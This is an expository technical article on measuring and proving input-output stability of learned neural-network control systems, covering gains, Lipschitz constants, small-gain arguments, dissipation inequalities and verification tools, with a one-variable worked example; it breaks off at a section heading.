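# Perturbation testing of learned control systems: how input-output stability is measured and judged

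## What a learned control system is and what input-output stability means

A learned control system is a machine or process, called the plant, run by a controller trained on data. The plant may be an aircraft, a robot arm or a mirror suspension. The learned controller, also called a policy, is a function, usually a neural network, that turns measurements into control commands. The plant and controller form a closed loop because the commands move the plant and the plant's motion changes the next measurements. Perturbation testing means deliberately changing something in this loop, such as a sensor reading, a force or a delay, and measuring how much the system's behaviour changes. The loop is input-output stable when small changes in its inputs always cause proportionately small changes in its outputs, and this property can serve as a criterion of robustness.

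Training alone does not guarantee input-output stability. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the guarantees that come with each family of learning methods. It lists "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error without a model of the plant. Anyone who needs a guarantee has to build it into the design or look for it after training.

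### The loop and the places where a perturbation enters

Schoellig and colleagues write the loop in discrete time, with k counting the time steps:

- Plant: x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)). The state x holds whatever describes the plant at that moment, such as positions and speeds; u is the control command and w is a disturbance from outside.
- Sensor: y(k) = h(x(k), v(k)). The measurement y depends on the state and on measurement noise v.
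- Controller: u(k) = π(y(k), r(k)). The policy π turns the measurement and a reference r, the behaviour that a person or planner asks for, into the next command.

A system with a single variable is enough to show most of what follows:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + w(k), with u(k) = −0.7(x(k) + v(k)),

and an actuator that cannot push harder than 1 in either direction. The task is to keep x at zero. Without control x grows by a fifth at every step, much as a leaning pole tips faster the further it leans. The controller pushes back with 0.7 times the measured x. It stands in for a trained network, which likewise has a slope and often a ceiling on its output. As long as the command stays below that ceiling, the two equations combine into

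x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k) − 0.7v(k),

so a deviation halves at every step.

| Where the perturbation enters | On a real machine | In the one-variable example |
|---|---|---|
| Command | a pilot or planner asks for a new target | the controller becomes u = −0.7(x + v − r) |
| Sensor reading | noise, or a constant offset | v |
| Action | a motor delivers more or less than the command | an error added to u, with the same effect as w |
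| Outside force | a gust or a shove | w |
| Timing | a slow computation delays the command | u depends on an earlier x |
| Physical parameters | a heavier payload, a worn joint | 1.2 becomes another number |

Commands, sensor errors, action errors and forces are signals, so a tester can divide the size of the response by the size of the signal. Delays and parameter changes alter the loop itself and can make it unstable. If the example had no limit on u, no added signal of finite size could make x grow without bound, but raising 1.2 to 1.8 would, because x would then grow by a tenth at every step even with the controller working. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) handle such changes by adding an uncertain block to the loop, next to the plant and the network. The block can represent a saturating actuator, a delay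 or dynamics missing from the model, and they look for bounds that hold for every block within a stated class.

### Signal size and gain

"Proportionately small" needs a number for the size of a whole signal, from the start of a run to its end. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, define several, of which control engineers mostly use the energy norm and the peak norm:

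‖w‖₂ = √( |w(0)|² + |w(1)|² + |w(2)|² + … )

‖w‖∞ = the largest |w(k)| over all k

A single shove of size 1 has a peak norm and an energy norm of 1. A steady wind of strength 1 also has a peak norm of 1, but its energy norm is infinite. For signals that never die out, engineers use the root-mean-square value, or they cut off the input and output at some time and require the bound to hold for every cutoff time. The peak norm suits a requirement such as "never more than 5 cm off the line", and the energy norm suits temporary disturbances.

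The gain from an input w to an output e is the largest ratio of their sizes over all allowed inputs, with the loop starting at rest:

gain = largest value of ‖e‖ / ‖w‖

The loop is input-output stable from w to e when this gain is finite. *Input–Output Stability* (Teel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2011) uses a more general definition, in which the bound on the output can be any continuous non-decreasing function of the input's size that starts at zero. Finite gain is the case in which that function is a straight line.

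In the example, a unit shove produces the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on in x. For a linear system, the peak gain is the sum of the absolute values of that sequence, here 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The energy gain is the highest point of the frequency response, the factor by which the system amplifies a sine wave at the worst frequency. It is also 2 here, at frequency zero, so a steady disturbance of 0.1 eventually holds x at 0.2. In larger systems the two gains usually differ. Sensor noise reaches x through the controller's slope, so its gain is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4.

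A tester who tried only the single shove would not find the gain of 2. The largest x after a shove of 1 is 1, and the ratio of the energy norms is about 1.15. Revealing the full factor of 2 takes a long steady push. Because the gain is the largest ratio over all inputs, any one run gives only a lower bound on it.

The definition refers to "allowed inputs" because u is limited. Once x passes 1.43, the controller is already pushing as hard as it can, and once x passes 5, the growth of 0.2x per step exceeds the largest push, so x never comes back. A single disturbance larger than 5 is enough to cause this. A steady disturbance slightly above 5/7, or about 0.71, is also enough, because it carries x past 1.43, where the controller can't push any harder. For disturbances whose peak stays at or below 5/7, the peak gain is exactly 2, and over all disturbances it is infinite. Because every machine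 has limited actuators, a claim about its gain is incomplete without a stated range of inputs.

### Comparing two runs

Feedback engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s to 1940s already judged linear circuits by the outputs they produced for given inputs. The general definition of input-output stability comes from the control theorist George Zames's 1966 paper, *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems*. Zames wanted conditions that did not require a system to be linear or to have constant properties. He judged a feedback loop by broad features of its input-output behaviour, roughly how much its parts amplify and delay signals, and he emphasised cases where the model is uncertain. According to *The Legacy of George Zames* (1998), an obituary essay by colleagues, he thought descriptions of internal state suited systems that physical law describes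 precisely, and he preferred to treat a system as a black box where any model is an approximation. A plant with a neural network in the loop fits the second case well.

Zames asked for two properties, boundedness and continuity. Today's names for them are finite-gain stability and incremental finite-gain stability, as *Soft and Hard Scaled Relative Graphs for Nonlinear Feedback Stability* (2025) notes. Boundedness is the finite gain of the previous paragraphs. Continuity concerns two runs of the same loop, with inputs w and w′ and outputs e and e′:

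incremental gain = largest value of ‖e − e′‖ / ‖w − w′‖

Incremental gain compares one run of the loop with another run instead of with the loop at rest. In a perturbation test, the tester runs the loop once undisturbed, then again with the perturbation added, keeping the starting state, commands and random draws the same. Dividing the size of the difference between the two records by the size of the perturbation gives a lower bound on the incremental gain. For runs with different starting states, the definition that Wang and colleagues use adds a term that depends only on those two states and is zero when they are equal.

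One reason to compare two runs when the loop contains a neural network is that the network's biases, the constant offsets in its layers, can move the loop's resting point or leave it without one. Deviation from rest then has no fixed meaning, but the difference between two runs always does. The same applies to a walking robot or an aircraft in a turn, which is never at rest while it operates.

In the linear range of the example both gains equal 2, because the difference between two runs of a linear system behaves like a run itself. In a nonlinear loop the two gains can differ. *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities* (Heath, Das and Carrasco, 2025) studies loops made of a linear system and one static nonlinear element, and discusses cases with a finite gain but no finite incremental gain. One such loop, driven by a periodic input, has at least two attracting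 oscillations. A brief change to the input can move the loop from one oscillation to the other, and the outputs of the two runs then differ permanently. The ratio of the output difference to the input difference therefore grows without limit as the recording gets longer.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Zames wanted continuity in the definition so that outputs would not be "critically sensitive to small changes in inputs", such as noise. Heath and colleagues answer that insensitivity to noise does not require a finite incremental gain. If every other input to the loop dies out, a finite gain ensures that weak noise causes only a weak response, and a somewhat stronger form of finite gain ensures the same when the other inputs settle to constant values. These results cover a regulator holding a set point but not a robot repeating a gait or tracking a moving target, for which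 comparing two runs remains more informative.

### Other meanings of "stable"

Bounded-input bounded-output stability, in its plain sense, requires only that an input with a finite peak never cause an output with an infinite one. Authors use the term loosely. Dahleh and colleagues define it as finite gain in the peak norm, which means the output's peak is at most a fixed multiple of the input's. Lecture notes from LTH, the engineering faculty of Lund University, define it as finite gain in the energy norm. The plain version is weaker than either. A device that squares its input turns every bounded signal into a bounded signal, but the ratio of output to input grows with the input, so no finite gain covers every input. The choice of norm can matter too. Dahleh and colleagues give the example of a system that outputs its first input value forever. Its peak gain is 1, but a single pulse gives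 it infinite output energy.

Stability of an equilibrium describes how the loop behaves with no inputs. An equilibrium is stable if the state stays near it after a small displacement, and asymptotically stable if the state also returns to it. Equilibrium stability does not imply input-output stability, nor the reverse. Dahleh and colleagues demonstrate the first point with the equation dx/dt = −x + e^(xu). With u = 0 the state settles at 1. With u held at 1 the right-hand side is always positive, since e^x is larger than x, and the state grows without bound. They demonstrate the second with a system whose output is the difference between two internal variables. Both variables can grow together while the difference stays small, so a tester who logs only the output would pass a machine that is heading for failure. Willems (1971) proved in *The Generation of Lyapunov Functions for Input-Output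 Stable Systems* that this cannot happen when inputs can bring the system to every state and every state shows up in the output to a uniform degree. This is a practical reason to log many signals.

Input-to-state stability combines the effect of the starting state with the effect of the disturbance. In the example, within the range where the actuator has force to spare, it reads

|x(k)| ≤ 0.5ᵏ |x(0)| + 2‖w‖∞

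Input-to-state stability means that the effect of the initial state dies out, leaving a bound on the state that depends on the size of the disturbance. Eduardo Sontag starts from a linear bound of this kind and then replaces both terms with nonlinear functions. In the version that Schoellig and colleagues give, the function for the initial state shrinks to zero over time, and the function for the disturbance increases from zero with its size. With no disturbance, the condition reduces to asymptotic stability. Unlike input-output stability, it covers the whole state and allows the response to grow faster than in proportion to the disturbance. *Notions of Input to Output Stability* (Sontag and Wang, 1999) compares several versions for a chosen output, all of which become input-to-state stability when the output is the complete state.

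### The sensitivity of the network and the sensitivity of the loop

Much of the literature on robust learned controllers measures something else, the Lipschitz constant of the network. This is the smallest number L for which

‖π(a) − π(b)‖ ≤ L ‖a − b‖

holds for every pair of inputs a and b, in other words the steepest slope anywhere. No plant and no passage of time enter into it. It has practical uses: according to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier work on humanoid robots imposed a Lipschitz constraint during training mainly to reduce oscillation in the robot's motion. The trouble begins when someone takes the number for a measure of the loop.

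In the one-variable example, the controller's Lipschitz constant is its slope. Recomputing the loop with different slopes gives the following results, which hold for signals small enough that the actuator doesn't reach its limit.

| Controller slope | Factor on x per step | Gain from w to x | Gain from v to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | unstable | unstable |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 |
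| 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | −0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| 2.3 | −1.1 | unstable | unstable |

Reducing the controller's slope from 0.7 to 0.3 makes it more than twice as smooth but makes the loop five times as sensitive to outside forces. Sensor noise also has a larger effect, even though the network is smoother, because the weaker controller corrects each error more slowly. The smoothest controller in the table, with a slope of 0.1, cannot stabilize the plant. A slope that is too steep also fails, because the controller overcorrects. The loop responds least at a slope of 1.2, where the controller's correction exactly cancels the plant's growth. This value depends on the plant, so it cannot be found by examining the network alone.

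In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) trained networks to swing up a simulated pendulum and hold it upright. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, an unconstrained network could no longer hold the pendulum upright, but a network with its Lipschitz constant capped at 4 could. Without disturbances, the capped network's reward was only slightly lower (−157 against −153). A cap of 3 harmed performance, which they attribute to the network being too smooth to represent the sharp switches in the best policy for this task. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) argues that one global cap cannot suit every region of the input space, and so can rule out the best policy.

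*Neural-ESO* (2026), which pairs a neural network with an observer that estimates disturbances, gives mean tracking errors for four caps:

| Cap on the Lipschitz constant | Error in familiar conditions | Error in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.73 cm | 1.69 cm |
| 0.5 | 0.71 cm | 0.63 cm |
| 1.0 | 0.37 cm | 1.53 cm |
| 2.0 | 1.43 cm | 2.59 cm |

The lowest and highest caps give larger errors than those in between, and the best cap depends on the conditions. The large errors vary widely from run to run, with standard deviations of 2 cm or more, so the ranking of the poor settings is uncertain. The paper attributes the failure at a cap of 0.2 to a network too stiff to fit its data, whereas the one-variable example failed because of weak feedback. In both cases, smoothness alone did not ensure good control.

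A bound on how much a network's output changes does not by itself bound how much the closed loop's behaviour changes. Barbara and colleagues describe two versions of an attack on a policy. In the full problem, the attacker alters the measurements to lower the reward of the whole loop. When the plant is unknown, attackers commonly solve a simpler problem and look for the alteration that changes the network's output most at each step, whatever its effect on the reward. This amounts to finding the network's local Lipschitz constant. *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies* (2025) aims to quantify how sensitive closed-loop behaviour is to pruning, which deletes weights from a trained network, but its bound limits only the change in the network's output. It presents such bounds as translating directly into safety margins, but safety margins also depend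 on the plant. In the one-variable example, lowering the slope from 0.7 to 0.1 and raising it to 1.3 change the command by the same amount for any small x, but the lower slope destroys stability, while the higher one cuts the gain from 2 to about 1.1.

Teel and colleagues point out that a loop can be stable when one of its components is unstable, and unstable when both are stable. The example's plant is unstable alone but well behaved in the loop. The plant x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k) is stable alone, but the controller u = −2.5x makes it oscillate ever more widely. A Lipschitz constant can still be useful in a proof about the loop. For instance, the small-gain theorem guarantees that the loop has a finite gain when the gains of plant and controller multiply to less than one. Wang and colleagues warn that replacing the network with a single number discards information about how it interacts with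 the plant, and can make the resulting bound far too pessimistic. In *React to Surprises* (2025), the controller is instead built so that the map from disturbance to output through the whole loop has a finite Lipschitz constant, and so that runs from different starting states converge.

### Choosing what to measure

The tester chooses the output to which a gain is measured. The functional measure quantifies how well the system does its job. Schoellig and colleagues define the task as minimising an objective J, which may represent tracking error, energy use or disturbance suppression; in reinforcement learning, the measure is a reward to maximise. These measures respond differently to perturbations. Tracking error in a linear loop grows in proportion to the disturbance, so one ratio describes it. Barbara and colleagues' pendulum reward subtracts the squares of angle, speed and torque, so for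 a linear loop near its target, doubling the disturbance quadruples the loss, and no single ratio holds at every size. A success rate, the share of trials that meet the task's goal, can stay at 100 per cent while the motion gets steadily rougher, then drop suddenly.

A finite gain also does not guarantee that the machine performs its task correctly. Suppose the task in the one-variable example is to bring x to 1, and the controller becomes u = −0.7(x − 1). The loop then settles where x = 0.5x + 0.7, which is at 1.4. It misses the target by 40 per cent every time, but its gain from w to x is still 2. Comparing a perturbed run with an unperturbed one cannot reveal this error, because both runs contain it and the subtraction removes it. According to *The Legacy of George Zames*, Zames regarded stabilising a system as a "preproblem" and thought that a satisfactory theory of control design needed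 better indicators of performance. A perturbation test therefore needs to record the functional measure of the unperturbed run as well as the gain. In the example, the unperturbed run has an error of 0.4, twice what a steady disturbance of 0.1 adds.

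## What mathematical proofs can guarantee

Any single run of the loop gives only a lower bound on its gain. An upper bound requires a proof that covers every allowed input. Such a proof usually relies on a certificate, which is a number, a matrix or a function that anyone can check against a written model of the plant and the controller. The simplest certificate consists of two gains.

### The small-gain theorem

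Suppose that the plant responds to its total input a with an output y, and that the controller responds to y with a command u. A disturbance w adds to the command, so a = u + w. Let g be the plant's gain and h the controller's, which means that ‖y‖ ≤ g‖a‖ and ‖u‖ ≤ h‖y‖. The small-gain theorem, which goes back to Zames's work of the 1960s, states that the loop has a finite gain if gh is less than 1. The proof follows the signal once around the loop:

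‖a‖ ≤ ‖w‖ + ‖u‖ ≤ ‖w‖ + gh‖a‖, and therefore ‖a‖ ≤ ‖w‖ / (1 − gh)

The output y is then at most g/(1 − gh) times as large as the disturbance. Intuitively, a disturbance returns from its first trip around the loop at no more than gh times its original size, and from its second at no more than (gh)² times, so the contributions from all trips add up to a finite total.

Moving gh‖a‖ to the left side is legitimate only if ‖a‖ is finite, which is part of what must be proved. The usual remedy is to cut off every signal at some time T, so that all the norms are finite and the argument works up to T. The resulting bound does not depend on T, so it holds for the whole run.

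The small-gain theorem is pessimistic because it uses only the size of each response and ignores its direction. It therefore treats a controller that pushes the state towards zero the same as one that pushes it away. For example, the plant x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k) has a peak gain of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the theorem guarantees stability only for controllers with a gain below 0.1, although the law u = −sx stabilises the plant for every s between −0.1 and 1.9.

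### The one-variable example and its limited actuator

The example plant, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + w(k), is unstable without control, so its gain is infinite and the theorem cannot accept any controller at all. The way out is to split the controller into a linear law and a remainder:

u = −0.7x + φ(x)

The linear law goes into the plant, which becomes x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + φ(x(k)) + w(k), a stable system with a gain of 2. The remainder φ is what the actuator limit takes away. It is zero as long as |x| is at most 1.43, where the controller still has force to spare. Beyond that point the command stays at −1 for positive x, so φ(x) = 0.7x − 1, and the ratio φ(x)/x is 0.7 − 1/x. Among states up to X in size, that ratio never exceeds 0.7 − 1/X. The small-gain condition is therefore

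2(0.7 − 1/X) < 1, which means X < 5

This is exactly the true stable region, since any state beyond 5 escapes.

The argument assumed that x stays below X, and that assumption needs its own proof. If |x| ≤ X, the next state is at most (0.5 + 0.7 − 1/X)X + |w| = 1.2X − 1 + |w|. This is no larger than X as long as |w| ≤ 1 − 0.2X. A wider range of states therefore leaves less room for disturbances and gives a larger gain bound:

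| Range of states, X | Largest φ(x)/x | Proved gain from w to x | Largest disturbance allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 0 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.50 | none | 0 |

The bound of 7.5 in the third row is exact when x starts at 3. A steady push of 0.4 then holds x there, because 3.6 − 1 + 0.4 = 3, and 3 is 7.5 times 0.4. When the loop starts at rest, the same push moves x only to 0.8, so the bound is nearly four times too large.

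Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, study almost the same system, x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) + u(k) with commands between −1 and 1. They note that any guarantee for an unstable plant with hard actuator limits has to be regional. They also show why a designer might want a controller that hits its limit. For starting states between −1 and 1, a linear controller that never exceeds the limit can have a slope of at most 1, while the clipped controller with slope 1.5 acts more strongly near zero. If starting states are spread evenly over that range, the expected total of x² is 1/3 + 1/36 with the clipped controller and at least 1/3 + 1/12 with any linear controller that respects the limit.

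Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, applied the same split to a cart that balances a pole. They trained a small network with 16 neurons per hidden layer and considered an error in the measured pole angle that an adversary can change at every step, indefinitely. Such an error has infinite energy, so they used peak norms. The small-gain condition, with the Lipschitz constant of the network's remainder as the gain, could certify errors of at most 0.014 degrees.

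A range check can replace the Lipschitz constant. A verification tool computes the largest output the network can produce for any measurement within a chosen range. If the plant's response to outputs up to that size, plus the error, keeps the measurement inside the range, no trajectory can leave it. With a limit of 0.7 degrees on the pole's angle, this check certified an error of about 0.07 degrees, 5.3 times larger than the small-gain method certified. The comparison favoured the small-gain method, because its Lipschitz constant was estimated by sampling, which can only understate it. The range check also works for a network whose output jumps between discrete levels and has no finite Lipschitz constant.

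The range check proves that the state stays bounded, but not that the upright position is a stable equilibrium. Wang, Weng and Daniel reply that the difference matters little when the perturbation never stops, since the pole will deviate from upright in either case. This is fair for a persistent error, but a user who also wants the pole to settle after the error ends needs a separate proof.

### Dissipation inequalities

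Small-gain arguments describe each part of the loop by its size alone. A dissipation inequality also keeps track of the state. The certificate is a storage function V(x), which is zero at rest and never negative, and it has to satisfy

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) ≤ γ²|w(k)|² − |e(k)|²

at every step, where e is the output of interest. One can think of V as energy stored in the loop: the disturbance supplies some, the output spends some, and the store cannot rise by more than the difference. Adding up the inequality from the first step to the last makes the intermediate values of V cancel. With a start at rest, V(x(0)) is zero and the final V is not negative, which leaves

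Σ|e(k)|² ≤ γ² Σ|w(k)|²

so the energy gain is at most γ. The proof never simulates a trajectory. Whoever checks it only has to confirm the inequality for a single step, for every x and w in the allowed range, and the sum takes care of runs of any length.

For the one-variable example take e = x and V = 2x². While the actuator has force to spare, the next state is 0.5x + w, and

V(0.5x + w) − V(x) = 2(0.5x + w)² − 2x² = −1.5x² + 2xw + 2w²

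Subtracting this from 4w² − x² leaves the slack in the inequality for γ = 2:

4w² − x² − (−1.5x² + 2xw + 2w²) = 2w² − 2xw + 0.5x² = 2(w − x/2)²

A square is never negative, so the gain is at most 2. The two sides of the inequality are equal only when x = 2w, the state that a long steady push produces, so no smaller γ would work. With V = px², the inequality for γ = 2 holds for all x and w only if (p − 2)² ≤ 0, so p must be 2. In larger systems, finding a suitable V takes most of the effort.

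The calculation holds only for |x| up to 1.43. By the same argument as before, x stays in that range if it starts there and |w| never exceeds 0.71. Without these conditions, the conclusion about the machine could be wrong even though the algebra is correct.

### Bringing in the neural network

A common building block of neural networks is the ReLU, the function max(v, 0). The limited controller in the example is itself a network of two such units:

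u = 1 − ReLU(0.7x + 1) + ReLU(0.7x − 1)

Two units pose no difficulty, but a trained policy may have hundreds, and nobody can expand squares by hand for each combination of active and inactive units. One approach is to replace the network in the proof with a few inequalities that it is certain to satisfy. For the remainder φ and states up to X, with δ = 0.7 − 1/X, one such inequality is

φ(δx − φ) ≥ 0

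It holds because φ always lies between 0 and δx. Engineers call this a quadratic constraint. They multiply it by a number λ ≥ 0 and add it to the dissipation inequality:

V(0.5x + φ + w) − V(x) + λφ(δx − φ) ≤ γ²w² − x²

The test is now whether this holds for all x, φ and w, with φ treated as a free variable. If it does, it also holds for the real φ, for which the added term is not negative, so the original dissipation inequality follows. Everything in the test is quadratic, so it reduces to checking the signs of a matrix's eigenvalues. A computer can search for V, λ and the smallest γ by semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation that solvers handle reliably. For X = 3, this gives V = 7.5x², λ of about 40.9 and γ = 7.5, which matches the figure in the table.

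Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, applied this approach to whole policies during training. The disturbance is the random exploration that reinforcement learning adds to commands. They describe the policy only by bounds on its gradient, with a lowest and a highest slope for each pair of measurement and command. A semidefinite program then tests whether every policy within those bounds gives a finite energy gain from exploration to output. The test does not use the network's weights, so training can keep changing them. The algorithm keeps the policy in the certified set by rescaling the weight matrices whenever the network's Lipschitz constant exceeds the certified value.

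The method requires the linear part of the plant to be stable without the policy, because a set of policies with slopes between −L and L includes the policy that does nothing. Under that policy, the state of the example plant with factor 1.2 grows without bound. For an unstable plant, Jin and Lavaei first add a conventional stabilising controller and let the network improve on it. They had to do this when testing aircraft flying in formation, where each aircraft measures only the distances to its neighbours.

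The largest slope that could be certified in that test depended on how much information about the policy the constraints included. When they treated the policy as an arbitrary function with a bounded Lipschitz constant, the largest certifiable constant was 0.8. Including the fact that each aircraft responds only to its own neighbours raised the limit to 1.2. Raising it to 2.5 also required monitoring the signs of the slopes during training. Where a slope had stayed positive for many iterations, its lower limit was set just below zero, which shrinks the set of policies that the proof has to cover. The guarantee then holds only while training keeps the slopes inside the narrower limits.

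Once the weights are fixed, a proof can use constraints on each unit inside the network, which can be much tighter. For a ReLU with input v and output z, neither z nor z − v is ever negative, and at least one of them is zero. The product of any two such quantities is therefore never negative, even when they belong to different units. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to products across time, such as one unit's output now and another's output two steps ago. Constraints of this kind, called integral quadratic constraints, need to hold only when added up over the run.

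The idea was tested on a small loop with two ReLU units. Each figure in the following table is a proved upper bound on the energy gain of that same loop.

| Properties used in the proof | Same step only | One step back | Two steps back | Three steps back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope between 0 and 1 | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
| Properties specific to ReLU | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |

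The upper bound on the same loop's gain fell from 14.22 to 1.136 as the description of its units improved, and the true gain may be lower. Vahedi Noori and colleagues also prove that looking further back in time never makes the best bound worse. Each computation took less than 1.5 seconds, but they call the system a simple academic example.

### Checking the nonlinear system directly

Quadratic constraints make sense for things an engineer does not know exactly, such as a motor's real strength. Using them for the sine in a pendulum's equation or for the network itself is wasteful, since the engineer knows both. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) keeps the constraints for the unknown parts and checks everything else directly. It uses α,β-CROWN, a program that takes a box of states and disturbances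 and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the slack in the inequality. If the bound is positive, the inequality holds everywhere in the box. Otherwise, the program splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, a procedure called branch and bound.

The certificate must show that no allowed disturbance can push the loop out of a region of states and that the dissipation inequality holds inside that region. The storage function is a quadratic function multiplied by a correction from a small neural network, and training adjusts it together with the controller. In each round, the algorithm samples states at random and also searches for the states and disturbances that violate the conditions most, because random sampling can miss a thin region where the inequality fails. Training then reduces the violations and rewards a larger region. When the search has found no violation for several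 rounds, the algorithm widens the set of states it considers. α,β-CROWN checks the result only after training, so the guarantee does not depend on how well the training went.

Junnarkar and colleagues tried the method on one system, a half-metre pendulum that a motor with limited torque has to hold upright. In one experiment, the motor is subject to a disturbance of up to 10 per cent of its maximum torque, and the certificate has to prove that the energy gain from the disturbance to the pendulum's angle and speed is at most 100. In the other, there is no outside disturbance, but the torque may differ from the command by up to 25 per cent, and the certificate has to prove stability. They measured success by the area of the certified region, with angle in radians and speed in radians per second.

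| Method | Area with gain bound | Time (minutes) | Area with uncertain torque | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Branch and bound, nothing retrained | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| Storage function retrained | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| Storage function and controller retrained | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

The largest region in the gain experiment is 78 times as large as the baseline's. Most of that improvement comes from the checker. With the same controller and storage function, replacing matrix inequalities with branch and bound made the region 51 times as large, and training added another factor of 1.5. The baseline region was also tiny.

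The gain bound of 100 is loose. By itself it would allow the largest disturbance, 0.075 newton metres, to produce a root-mean-square state of 7.5, although a pendulum hanging straight down is only 3.14 radians from upright. The experiment shows that the method can cover a large region, but gives little evidence of how small a gain it could prove.

The best region with uncertain motor torque is a third smaller than the best one in the gain experiment and took more than three times as long to compute. Torque uncertainty may not be the only cause, because the two experiments also differ in what the certificate must prove and in the size of the storage network. With matrix inequalities, the region with uncertain torque is instead five times larger than the one in the gain experiment.

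If the final check fails, the designer has to retrain the controller. Calafiore and El Ghaoui describe a cycle in which the next round of training adds a penalty for violating the matrix inequality. They accept a controller only once it passes the check, and they recommend describing any result short of that as simulation evidence.

### Distance from a trusted system

A controller can have a finite gain and still perform poorly, like the one that settled at 1.4 instead of 1. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) addresses this by choosing a reference system that already behaves as desired and proving a bound on how much the neural loop's output can differ from the reference system's. The main measure is the energy norm of the difference between the two outputs, divided by the combined energy norm of the reference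 system's input and state. Another measure uses the peak of the difference.

The proof models the difference itself as a system. By the mean value theorem, the difference between the network's outputs at two points equals its gradient at some point between them times the difference between the points. The proof can therefore replace the network with a linear term whose coefficient varies within a known range. Integral quadratic constraints cover the rest, such as the gap between an angle and its sine.

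For a one-joint robot arm controlled by a network with 13 hidden units, Zenati and Aouf report a bound of 0.040, meaning that the energy norm of the deviation is at most 4 per cent of the combined norm of the command and the reference motion. This bound is hard to reconcile with the coefficients in the article. Near zero, the network's torque differs from the reference controller's by 10.21 times the angle minus 16 times the command. The reference arm follows a small constant command r exactly, so the mismatch is about 5.8r. Under the article's error equation, that mismatch produces an angle error of about half of r or more.

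They also use the energy bound to draw a band around the reference motion in which the arm should always stay. In continuous time, an energy bound does not imply such a band, because a tall but very short spike contains little energy, so the peak measure is the right one to use. They also apply the method to a neural controller for a lander in the Martian atmosphere, with headwinds of up to 20 metres per second. The idea suits learned controllers in particular, because many of them learn by imitating a controller that engineers already trust.

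### Pessimistic bounds

When a search for a certificate fails, the loop may be unstable, or the method may be too crude. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2022) shows that no method can always resolve this ambiguity, because it is undecidable whether a linear plant with a ReLU controller returns to rest from every starting state. This means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in all cases. The proof uses the fact that two ReLU units can reproduce a limited actuator, as in the example above. Earlier work had already shown that the question is undecidable for linear systems whose states are limited in the same way.

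That result concerns the worst case over all systems, and tests on particular systems have gone better. Korda describes each ReLU exactly, by the conditions z ≥ 0, z ≥ v and z(z − v) = 0, and then searches for a polynomial storage function. In his tests on random loops, the method certified every loop that was stable by construction and rejected every unstable one. He calls this remarkable and notes that his theory does not explain it. Random loops may be easier to certify than trained ones.

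The pessimism of these guarantees has identifiable sources. In Jin and Lavaei's work, it comes from treating the policy as a sum of separate pieces that can vary independently, each within its own slope limits. They prove that their test succeeds whenever the loop would be stable for every such combination of pieces. The small-gain theorem is pessimistic because it ignores the direction of the response, and using a storage function removes much of that pessimism.

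Searches for violations also show how much a better checker could enlarge the proven region. For the retrained pendulum controller, Junnarkar and colleagues proved the conditions for a region of area 12.5 and found no violation in a region of area 13.1. Unless the search missed something, a better checker could add at most about 5 per cent for that controller and storage function.

### The size of the system

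Exact descriptions take computing time. On a laptop, Korda certified a loop with 10 state variables and 500 neurons in 59 seconds, and one with 50 state variables and 10 neurons in 46 seconds. With 50 state variables and 100 neurons, the software had not finished setting up the problem after two hours. Depth was less of an obstacle, and a network with 30 layers of 20 neurons took 16 seconds. These times are for proving stability. He also derives a test for the energy gain but does not time it.

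The pendulum controller that took up to two hours to train and verify had only two internal states and eight ReLU units. Some of the computing time is avoidable. Zhang and Xu's *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* certifies loops in which the plant's coefficients may lie anywhere within stated intervals. One test checks every combination of extreme values, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. It took 673 seconds for a chain of three carts joined by springs and did not finish within three hours for four carts. A simplified test took 0.17 seconds for three carts and 0.32 seconds for four, and the region it certified for three carts was less than 1 per cent smaller.

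Jin and Lavaei take another approach, leaving the network's interior out of the proof and using only limits on its slopes. The network's size then doesn't affect the semidefinite program, but the proof must cover every function within the same slope limits, so the result is more pessimistic. None of these methods yet covers a policy that steers by camera images, because the proof would need a model of how each image depends on the state. The examples here all use low-dimensional measurements such as angles and positions.

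### Dependence on the plant model

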